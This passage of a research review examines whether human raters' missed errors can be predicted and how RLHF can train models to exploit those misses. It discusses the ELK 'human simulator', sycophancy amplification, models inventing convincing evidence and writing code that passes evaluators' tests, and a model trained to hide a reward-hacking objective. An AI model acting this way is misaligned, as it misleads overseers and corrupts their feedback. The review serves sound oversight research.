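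The closest thing to a missed error occurred when a team's wrong answer matched one agent's and the other agent had the right answer. Teams kept the wrong answer in 20 of these 31 cases, including 17 of the 21 where they were confident in it and 3 of the 10 where they were unsure. When no agent shared their mistake, teams failed to adopt an available right answer only 2% of the time. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a rater's existing beliefs could predict misses much better than quotation marks do. A developer would have to ask raters for those beliefs in advance.

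Teams also improved with practice. Their share of inaccurate decisions fell from 28% to 18% over the rounds. When the agents disagreed, teams' success at picking the right agent rose from 27% to 75%, apparently on the hardest questions. A predictor fitted to the early rounds would have predicted too many mistakes in the later ones.

### Judgments about who wrote a text

Two larger studies used features of a text to predict whether people would attribute it to a human or a machine. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) ran six experiments in which 4,600 people judged job-related, dating and Airbnb host profiles. In the three main experiments, participants correctly identified whether a human or a machine had written a profile only 50% to 52% of the time.

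People made some of the same mistakes. For example, they tended to attribute first-person pronouns and mentions of family to human authors, although neither was a reliable sign of one. A regression on a small set of such simple features predicted individual judgments in held-out data with 57.6% accuracy. A language model trained on the judgments, without features chosen by the researchers, reached 58.1%. Both were only slightly more accurate than the base rate of about 52%.

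Part of the reason is that people rarely agreed with each other (Fleiss' κ of 0.07). A predictor that sees only the text can predict only the part of a judgment that different people share. If half of all judgments go each way, its accuracy can't exceed

½ + ½√κ

which is about 63% when κ is 0.07. The two predictors had therefore achieved more than half of the possible improvement. The same limit applies to error detection. If raters rarely miss the same errors, no feature of the output can predict well whether a given rater will miss one, and the developer needs information about the rater as well.

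Even a weak predictor can help find extreme cases. Jakesch and colleagues used their classifiers to select machine-written profiles that should seem especially human. New participants judged these to be human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for unselected ones. This shows that the predictions worked on new people, but not that they would work on a different kind of rater.

In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed each of 3,824 people a short story and two answers to a question about it, one by a person and one by GPT-4 or GPT-5. Participants had to identify either the human answer or the AI answer. Regressions on 12 features, including length, typos and punctuation, predicted participants' choices better than regressions fitted to shuffled data.

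GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, so length was a useful cue for telling them apart. GPT-5's answers were not longer, but participants still gave weight to length. Participants who often used chatbots did not make this mistake when looking for the AI answer, and paid more attention to punctuation and typos. This suggests that people revise their cues with experience, though frequent users may differ in other ways. A predictor of missed errors could also become outdated when the models or the raters change.

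Asking raters which features they notice might reduce the number of labels needed. In the GPT-4 experiment, there was a moderate match between the features people mentioned and those that predicted their choices (a similarity of 0.62 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match). The match was weaker in the GPT-5 experiment. Raters' accounts could therefore help a developer decide which features to measure, but not how much weight to give each one.

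### Language models as simulated raters

A developer can ask a language model to act as the rater instead of choosing features. This takes few or no labelled examples. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this approach directly. In the study, 19 undergraduates and three models (GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) judged whether answers to 40 competition-style mathematics problems were right, sometimes seeing only the answer and sometimes also the reasoning behind it.

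The table shows how often the models agreed with the students. The last column gives the agreement expected if the students' mistakes were independent of the models'. If half the answers are correct and neither rater favours one verdict, this is approximately (2a − 1)(2b − 1) for two raters who are right with probabilities a and b.

| What they saw, and how the model judged | Models' accuracy | Students' accuracy | Agreement (κ) | Expected if mistakes are unrelated |
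|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone, immediate verdict | 55% | 84% | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Answer alone, after reasoning | 85% | 84% | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Answer and justification, immediate verdict | 85% | 81% | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Answer and justification, after reasoning | 91% | 81% | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Nearly all of the agreement between the students and the models, about 0.5, could arise because both were usually right, though Zhu and colleagues consider it high enough for models to stand in for people. Agreement is noticeably higher than expected in only one row, and with about 150 student judgments in each setting, that gap of 0.07 could easily be chance. The study therefore gives little evidence that models miss the same errors as people, which is what a developer needs to know to predict misses.

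The near-zero agreement in the first row is also weak evidence about models in general, because Zhu and colleagues selected the problems so that models' immediate verdicts on the answer alone would be right about half the time.

Model raters may also be less sensitive to style than people are. In a test without human raters, Zhu and colleagues rewrote justifications as numbered steps, in more formal prose or in simpler language. These changes shifted the models' balanced accuracy by between −0.08 and +0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no consistent direction. If style affects people more than it affects models, as source labels did in an earlier experiment, model raters would not reproduce the effects that a developer wants to predict.

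*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) trained a fairly small model, a 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, to simulate users. The trained model predicted users' ratings almost as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro did from a prompt. But ratings, like preference labels, don't show whether the user missed an error.

A high correlation with human scores can also hide systematic mistakes. In *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of executive decisions, DeepSeek V4-Pro's scores correlated more strongly with people's scores than people's scores did with each other, but the model overrated the best systems and underrated the worst. The paper attributes the strong correlation to this exaggerated spread. Like a predictor fitted to a different rater pool, such a model might rank outputs correctly but misjudge the miss rate.

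Comparing a model with a handful of raters can also be misleading. In the toxicity study by Amin and colleagues, a single model estimate roughly matched the average of three to five ratings. For missed errors, a predictor could meet that standard without looking at the output. If raters miss 40% of errors on average, and the miss rates of individual errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, always guessing 40% would estimate each error's miss rate as accurately as averaging five raters' verdicts on it. A constant guess would presumably have done badly in the toxicity study because the comments ranged widely in toxicity, but a test on missed errors should still include one as a baseline.

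Raters' behaviour can also help predict their misses. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) planted misinformation in a model's responses and compared people who used it in their work with people who didn't. Those who relied on it heavily kept returning to the responses and ended up trusting them, even when they hesitated and asked follow-up questions. Those who relied on it little read the task carefully at the start and worked more independently after checking the response. A developer could easily record such behaviour, but only after the rater has begun work, so it can't help decide which outputs to send to that rater.

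### Is the rater easier to predict than the truth?

Guessing whether raters will miss an error can take far less effort than working out the correct answer. In the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, people missed about 63% of GPT-3.5's wrong answers on law, medicine and Lojban. Someone who knows nothing about these subjects could be right about 63% of the time by predicting that people would miss every wrong answer.

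Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain why this might matter for training. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond. One part predicts what a camera will show, and another, the *reporter*, answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on situations they understand, hoping to get a *direct translator*, which puts what the AI has worked out into human terms. They may instead get a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that answer. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a fake scene, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

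The argument starts from the premise that training labels record people's verdicts, so a reporter can fit the labels perfectly by predicting those verdicts. Labels could instead come from better-informed people, such as someone who deliberately tampers with the camera and so knows what happened even if others watching would be fooled. But a reporter could still fit these labels by reasoning as well as possible with human concepts, and it would then fail on tampering that no human could understand. AI assistants could teach people more, though Christiano and colleagues worry that teaching people everything the AI knows could take far more resources than training the AI.

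A further premise is that training can't distinguish the two reporters when people's labels are right, because both give the same answers and so have the same training loss. When people make mistakes, the human simulator fits the labels better because it copies the mistakes. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) counters with a mathematical argument that, under its assumptions, the ambiguity disappears if the situations people understand are varied enough. But this requires people to understand those situations correctly, and raters often accept errors even in short, ordinary answers.

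The last premise is that when both reporters fit the data, training might produce the human simulator because it is simpler or faster to compute. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that intuition may favour the direct translator, because it only has to specify how human concepts correspond to parts of the AI's picture of the world, while the human simulator must include a model of how people reason. But if the AI's picture becomes much larger and stranger than ours, the translation may become more complicated, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size.

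Penalizing computation might help, since the direct translator can reuse work the AI has already done. Christiano and colleagues doubt this is enough, because the human reasoning needed in training may not take much computation, but they don't rule it out. They also consider penalizing reporters that answer only after the AI has finished predicting the video, since the AI may predict a theft before it predicts what the camera will show. Their counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera first. The AI can then predict what people will believe before it predicts whether the thief will take the diamond.

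The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a follow-up to the original report, considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator could defeat this by picking at random among the situations consistent with the video.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) gives some reason for optimism, citing research in which models could estimate whether their own answers were right and researchers found information related to truth in models' internal activations. If a model has already worked out the truth, reporting it may take little extra effort. The paper proposes training models on evaluations of varying quality, so that they can later act as if an ideal evaluator were judging them. But even if a model contains this information, training may not lead it to base its answers on it.

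Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they find one plausible situation where it fails, so their argument shows that training could produce a human simulator, but not that predicting people is usually easier than finding the truth. In the authorship studies, it wasn't easier. Jakesch and colleagues identified machine-written profiles with 58.8% accuracy using a simple rule based on whether other readers found them repetitive or nonsensical, and they predicted people's judgments about as accurately. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, the 12 features identified the true author 98% of the time for GPT-4 and 92.5% for GPT-5, while people shown GPT-5's answers were right about 55% to 65% of the time.

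Authorship may be an unusual case, because surface features are direct evidence of who wrote a text but not of whether its statements are true. A predictor based on surface features also needs far fewer resources than a human simulator, because it only has to find a few regularities in what raters accept, while the simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning about any situation. But it is less accurate for errors that raters would catch by reasoning about the content.

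### How accurate a predictor must be to change behaviour

Whether an imperfect predictor matters depends on the rewards. Suppose a model doesn't know the right answer to a question. It earns 1 point if a rater accepts a wrong answer, loses 1 point if the rater catches it, and earns 0.4 points for admitting ignorance. If q is the probability that the rater catches the error, a wrong answer earns on average

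(1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

Admitting ignorance scores 0.4, and a wrong answer scores more than that on average only if raters catch the error less than 30% of the time. If raters catch 60% of errors, a wrong answer scores −0.2 on average, so admitting ignorance is better. A predictor changes this only if it can identify errors that raters catch less than 30% of the time.

| How the predictor divides the errors | Accuracy | Best average score |
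|---|---|---|
| No division: raters catch 60% | 60% | 0.40 |
| Half caught 85% of the time, half 35% | 75% | 0.40 |
| Half caught 95% of the time, half 25% | 85% | 0.45 |
| One tenth caught 20% of the time, the rest 64% | 66% | 0.42 |

The predictor with 66% accuracy is useful here because it finds a small group of errors that raters usually miss, while the one with 75% accuracy is useless because even in its better half a wrong answer earns only 0.3 on average. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of the incentive to give wrong answers, and studies of missed errors should also report how often raters catch the errors that a predictor ranks as least likely to be caught.

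Training can make wrong answers with certain features more common if the reward model predicts that raters will score them above admissions of ignorance. This can happen without the model being trained having to calculate which errors raters will miss.

Developers can change the threshold. If a caught error costs L points and admitting ignorance earns s, a wrong answer pays only when

q < (1 − s) / (1 + L)

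Raising the reward for admitting ignorance from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the threshold from 30% to 25%, so the predictor with 85% accuracy would only break even. Raising the penalty for a caught error from 1 to 3 points lowers the threshold to 15%. But a large penalty also discourages answers that are probably right, especially if raters sometimes reject right answers.

The example so far assumes that the model has no chance of being right. If its answer is right with probability p, and raters accept every right answer, the model gains by answering when q(1 − p) is below 0.3. At p = 0.5, this means raters must catch fewer than 60% of errors. A model that is right half the time would therefore neither gain nor lose on average by answering every question, even if it could not predict raters.

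A predictor too weak for deciding when to give a wrong answer can still be quite useful to a developer who wants to find missed errors. Suppose errors are equally common in the two halves of the outputs, and raters catch 85% of them in one half and 35% in the other. Sending only the second half to specialists who catch every error would find 81% of the errors that raters miss, at half the cost of having specialists review everything.

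## What reward models and trained models learn about raters

Developers who use RLHF with a reward model already have a predictor of raters' judgments, but it usually learns from preference labels, so it predicts which outputs raters will choose, not which errors they will miss. A reward model can also give a surface feature much more weight than raters do, or reward one that raters dislike.

### How a cue gains weight

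Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula. Chatbot Arena uses it to fit one strength per language model, whereas a reward model computes a score r for every response y to a prompt x:

P(y₁ chosen over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Training adjusts the scores so that the formula gives high probabilities to the choices in the data.

Consider a very simple reward model that adds w points if an answer contains a list and ignores everything else. It learns only from pairs in which one answer has a list and the other doesn't. If raters chose the list in a share p of those pairs, the best-fitting weight is

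w = ln(p / (1 − p))

w is positive whenever p is above one half, whatever the reason. Suppose raters care only about accuracy and choose a right answer over a wrong one 80% of the time. If the answer with the list is the right one in 75% of the pairs, raters choose it 65% of the time (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2). Then w is 0.62, so a list raises an answer's score even though raters don't value lists.

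If the reward model could also identify the right answer, w would be zero, because accuracy would explain all the choices. Real reward models identify only some right answers, so they can assign part of accuracy's weight to cues that accompany it. The resulting errors are largest when only the wrong answer has the list. In that case, the simple reward model predicts that raters will choose the wrong answer 65% of the time, but they choose it only 20% of the time.

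### Where reward models and people disagree

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models with people on pairs of answers designed to differ in only one feature. The features were length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user, each tested on 100 questions. GPT-4o produced the pairs using the double-rewrite method of Reber and colleagues, first amplifying the feature and then reducing it.

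Three people voted on each pair. Prolific workers voted on the pairs for four of the features, but the researchers voted on those for vagueness because the questions required specialist knowledge. The four reward models had between 2 and 27 billion parameters and were all trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork.

*Skew* is the share of pairs in which a reward model scored the amplified version higher. *Miscalibration* is the share in which its choice differed from the majority vote.

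| Feature | Skew, reward models | Share of pairs in which people preferred the amplified version | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | under 44% |
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | 12.6% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | lower | over 50% |
| Agreement with the user | lower than for people | about 50% | 40.6% |

The limit given for length follows from the average miscalibration of 39.4%. The reward models matched people on structure, favoured jargon too much, and had the opposite preference on length. They mispredicted people's votes for more than half of the pairs, whereas always guessing that people would prefer the version with less jargon would have been wrong for only 21%.

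These people disliked extra length, although raters in many other studies preferred longer answers. The rewrites were meant to add words without substance, whereas longer answers usually contain more information.

Skew shows how consistently a reward model favours a feature, not how much weight it gives that feature. If two answers are identical except that one uses a list, a reward model that adds a hundredth of a point for lists will score that answer higher every time. A skew of 89.5% could therefore come from a small weight.

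Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for the source of these weights in 2,500 examples from the training data. When only one of the two answers was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. By the formula above, these shares give weights of 0.64 and 0.18. They describe the choices as human, but Skywork combines several datasets. In one, OffsetBias, a model wrote the rejected answers with deliberate errors, so some of the labels aren't raters' verdicts.

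On the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature made an answer slightly less likely to win people's votes (an average correlation of −0.12) and more likely to get the higher reward model score (+0.36). The human votes were noisy. The published agreement rates imply that all three voters agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs that had a majority. Coin flips between the two answers would produce 25%, though voters could also declare a tie, which lowers the expected figure. Such noise would shrink the correlation for people towards zero and raise miscalibration, but wouldn't by itself reverse the correlation's sign.

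The answers in the experiment contained no planted errors, so the results can't show whether reward models predict missed errors any better than they predict these preferences.

### Patterns and exceptions

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) separated the general patterns reward models learn from what the models remember about particular examples. They trained a reward model 25 times on different subsets of PRISM, and did the same with Community Alignment. Each pair of responses was in the training data for 20 runs and left out of the other five. They kept all of a rater's choices together, so the reward model in those five runs was tested on raters it had not learned from.

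In a regression, differences in features such as length, complexity and emotional tone, together with information about the raters and conversations, explained 52% of the variation in how well the reward models predicted unseen PRISM pairs, and 38% for Community Alignment. The reward models predicted that raters would choose longer answers and answers that complied with the request. They could learn exceptions, such as a rater choosing a one-word reply, mostly when those exact pairs were in the training data. For new pairs, they followed the general pattern.

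The reward models learned some patterns that were specific to the dataset. In PRISM, which compares 21 language models, the strongest predictor was which model had written each response. In Community Alignment, the reward models did much worse on unseen choices by people with at most a secondary education, almost all of whom had joined in a second wave of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference between these people and other users in English proficiency or topics, and suspect that the reward models had learned something about the recruitment wave. Predictors found in one rater pool may therefore not work in another. The study used a small model with one billion parameters, and its regressions show only associations.

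Standard accuracy tests can miss such problems. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that corrupting one sixth to one third of the training labels halved the reward signal but barely changed accuracy on pairs. Random label errors can have this effect. If raters choose the better answer 80% of the time and someone reverses 22% of the labels at random, the better answer still wins 67% of the time. A reward model trained on those labels would still score the better answer higher, but by half as much.

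### How training amplifies a bias

A small error in a reward model can have a large effect on the language model that developers train with it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed this for agreement with a user's false belief. In an idealized form of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each response by e^(βr) and then rescales. The number β expresses how strongly training pursues reward rather than staying close to the original model. If a feature adds Δ points and scores are otherwise distributed alike with and without it, then

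new odds of the feature = old odds × e^(βΔ)

For example, with the weight of 0.62 for lists and a β of 3, a model that originally used lists in 20% of its answers would use them in 62% after training. A feature that the original model never produced would stay absent, because its odds start at zero.

Whether a reward model favors agreement depends on the average log odds that raters choose an agreeing answer over a correcting one. This average can favor one kind of answer even when the other wins most of the votes. Suppose the agreeing answer wins 60% of votes in nine pairs and 1% in a tenth. It wins 54% of votes overall, but the average log odds are negative because the tenth pair outweighs the other nine. A reward model that fits these choices would on average score corrections higher.

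Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on about 30% to 40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several samples made agreement more common, and the effect grew with the number of samples. On the rest, it made agreement less common. The reward models therefore scored corrections higher on most questions, but using them for training or selection could still make the answers to a substantial minority of questions worse.

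The researchers also suggest, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when people rate answers to their own prompts. This would fit Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results for Chatbot Arena.

### Raters before and after RLHF

Wen and colleagues measured whether people miss more errors in a model's outputs after RLHF. The models they used, Llama 2 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 7B, are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so the results are best read as an early demonstration.

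In the first task, Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people from Upwork, a freelancing site, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could read the passage. In the second task, DeepSeek-Coder wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct. The students could write tests and run the code. Each task used 250 questions, and the evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

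The researchers used two reward models for the questions. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about such passages, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programs, they replaced the reward model with a simple rule that rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for the problem. In a pilot study, evaluators had relied on an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own per program. The rule's verdicts correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between evaluators and 0.49 between actual correctness and evaluators' verdicts.

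| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. Miss rates rose by 24.1 points with the first reward model, 23.5 with the second, and 18.3 for programs. These rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise.

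A higher criterion doesn't seem to explain the rise, because evaluators didn't consistently reject fewer correct outputs. If we treat correctness as constant, the published figures imply that correct outputs rejected by evaluators, as a share of all outputs, rose by about 5 points with the first reward model, fell by 1 point with the second, and stayed the same for programs. The evaluators' sensitivity therefore fell. They spent no less time on the trained model's outputs, and 71% to 90% of them, depending on the setting, made more mistakes on these outputs.

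Wen and colleagues compared the outputs and the evaluators' comments to find out what training had changed. In the question task, the model invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence it invented after training was more relevant and convincing. The original model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, whereas the trained model's arguments were more consistent and its fallacies subtler. After training, wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, made fewer of the common mistakes evaluators looked for, and often passed every test evaluators wrote.

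Only some of these are surface features, such as quotations, statistics and tangled nested loops. Consistency and subtle fallacies are properties of the reasoning, and passing an evaluator's tests depends on what the program does. The programs also became harder to read, so the usual worry that polished output hides errors doesn't apply to this task.

### Problems with the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the code and found that the reward models for the question task never received the passage. They scored each argument using only the question and the two possible answers, so their scores could hardly reflect whether the model's answer was correct. During training, the language model received so little of the passage that it could hardly learn to answer correctly. According to GPT-4o, 86%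 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer.

When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training with the Arena reward model, the language model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time. They then gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the language model reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of stagnating. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, the model did little better than chance, so access to the full passage accounts for much of the improvement.

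The replication covered only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. Even if a model is right 72% of the time, raters might miss more of its errors than before. The programming experiment also cut off about a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect in that experiment.

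The forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say truncation is common in popular training software, and that they withheld the passage to simulate raters with no time to check a long document. That is reasonable to study, but their evaluators had the passage, and the original paper did not mention the restriction.

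People did miss more errors in the trained models' outputs, but the critique changes the likely cause. In the question task, the reward models were close to the simple reward model that sees only lists. They couldn't check accuracy, so they could reward only features that tend to accompany it. The experiment shows what can happen under those conditions, but gives little indication of how large the effect is when the reward model has the information it needs.

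### Three explanations for a higher miss rate

Three things could cause raters to miss more errors after a model is trained. Training may have made a persuasive cue more common in both correct and incorrect outputs. It may have favoured outputs whose errors are hard to see. Or the model may have learned to represent what raters will notice and to use this when it writes.

To show that a cue is responsible for missed errors, researchers would have to measure it in right and wrong outputs before and after training, then remove it from the trained model's outputs and see whether new raters catch more errors. Some studies have taken the first step. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, more than 80% of responses received an evaluator's top rating, but responses also more often contained empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and misleading but literally true statements.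 Hosking and colleagues found that an RLHF-trained model's outputs were unusually assertive, which also fits this explanation. Wen and colleagues measured the complexity of wrong programs, but did not test whether evaluators would catch more errors in simpler versions.

To show that the errors themselves have become harder to see, researchers would have to hold the presentation constant, for example by restating each wrong claim in the same plain style. The programming results come closest to showing this. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test an evaluator wrote, and afterwards they could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set, against 58.3% for the original model's program. The reward was for passing easy tests, so training would favour programs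 with errors that easy tests don't reveal, and evaluators who wrote similar tests would miss the same errors.

This kind of selection doesn't require the model to have any information about raters. The sampling in Shapira and colleagues' experiment didn't change the language model.

Researchers would need much stronger evidence to show that a model represents what raters notice. They would have to find information in the model's activations that predicts which of its errors raters will catch, beyond what surface features and question difficulty predict. They would also have to show that altering this information changes which errors the model makes. It would be another sign if the model made different errors when given different information about who will check its work.

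None of these studies provides such evidence. Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict evaluators' tests, but selection explains the same result. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to detect wrong programs. The probe did little better than chance, although a similar method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code. The probe tested whether the activations reveal errors, not whether they predict raters' judgments, so the result neither supports nor rules out a human simulator like the one Christiano and colleagues describe.

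Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit biases in reward models while concealing that objective, and released it in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*. The model shows that deliberate training can produce this behavior, but not that ordinary RLHF does.

### Removing cues from reward models and judges

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct their reward models with more training examples. They took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer, and trained the reward models to keep scoring the chosen answer higher. They used 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. The table gives the change in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

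| Feature | Change in skew | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Agreement with the user | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The method clearly brought the reward models closer to human preferences on jargon and vagueness. It may have moved them further away on structure and agreement, because they had not been overvaluing these features. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

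In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven reward models and eleven language-model judges for twelve kinds of bias. For the stylistic biases, they rewrote pairs of answers so that the worse answer had more of the stylistic cue and the better one had less, then counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

| Cue added to the worse answer | Seven reward models | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
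|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 12.5–38.2% | 11.2% | 66.0% |
| Attractive formatting | 20.4–50.2% | 22.1% | 41.1% |
| Assertive wording | 6.3–28.1% | 5.9% | 35.3% |
| Citations and authorities | 3.5–12.4% | 3.1% | 28.2% |

Formatting had a larger effect than citations on every reward model. But any rewrite of an answer changes some verdicts, and the percentages leave out wrong verdicts that became right. When changes in both directions are counted across all the biases, accuracy fell from 69% to 48% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only from 84% to 82% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 83% to 82% for one of the best reward models. The strongest judges therefore depended less on these cues than the table suggests.

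To reduce the bias, Zhou, Huang and colleagues also added to the training data rejected answers that combined a cue with subtle errors. The share of correct verdicts that became wrong was 12.2% for a reward model based on Qwen2.5 7B, compared with 33.3% under standard training, and 9.3% for one based on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 31.2%. Both models did slightly better on one general test, RewardBench, but somewhat worse on another, JudgeBench.

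These results may partly reflect a new bias against the stylistic cues. After the training, both reward models were more accurate on pairs with the added cues than on the original pairs (80.5% against 75.5%, and 83.7% against 77.2%). The cues were always stronger in the worse answer, so a reward model could do well by penalizing them. It would then score a right answer too low if that answer was long or well formatted. Testing this would require pairs in which the better answer has the cue.

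Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward when a response agrees with a false belief. In the simple case where agreement adds Δ points, the penalty is Δ, which leaves agreement as common as it was before training. They prove that this changes the outcome of training as little as possible, but they have not tested it. The method also depends on a reliable way to detect agreement. According to *DynaCF* (2026), many existing methods similarly require developers to specify the cues in advance, so they can't help with cues nobody has thought of.

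If raters miss more errors in well-formatted answers, a developer should remove formatting as a cue from a reward model used for training, but keep it in a model that predicts which errors raters miss. Doing both would require two separate models, and the developer would have to train the predictor on error labels checked against gold labels.
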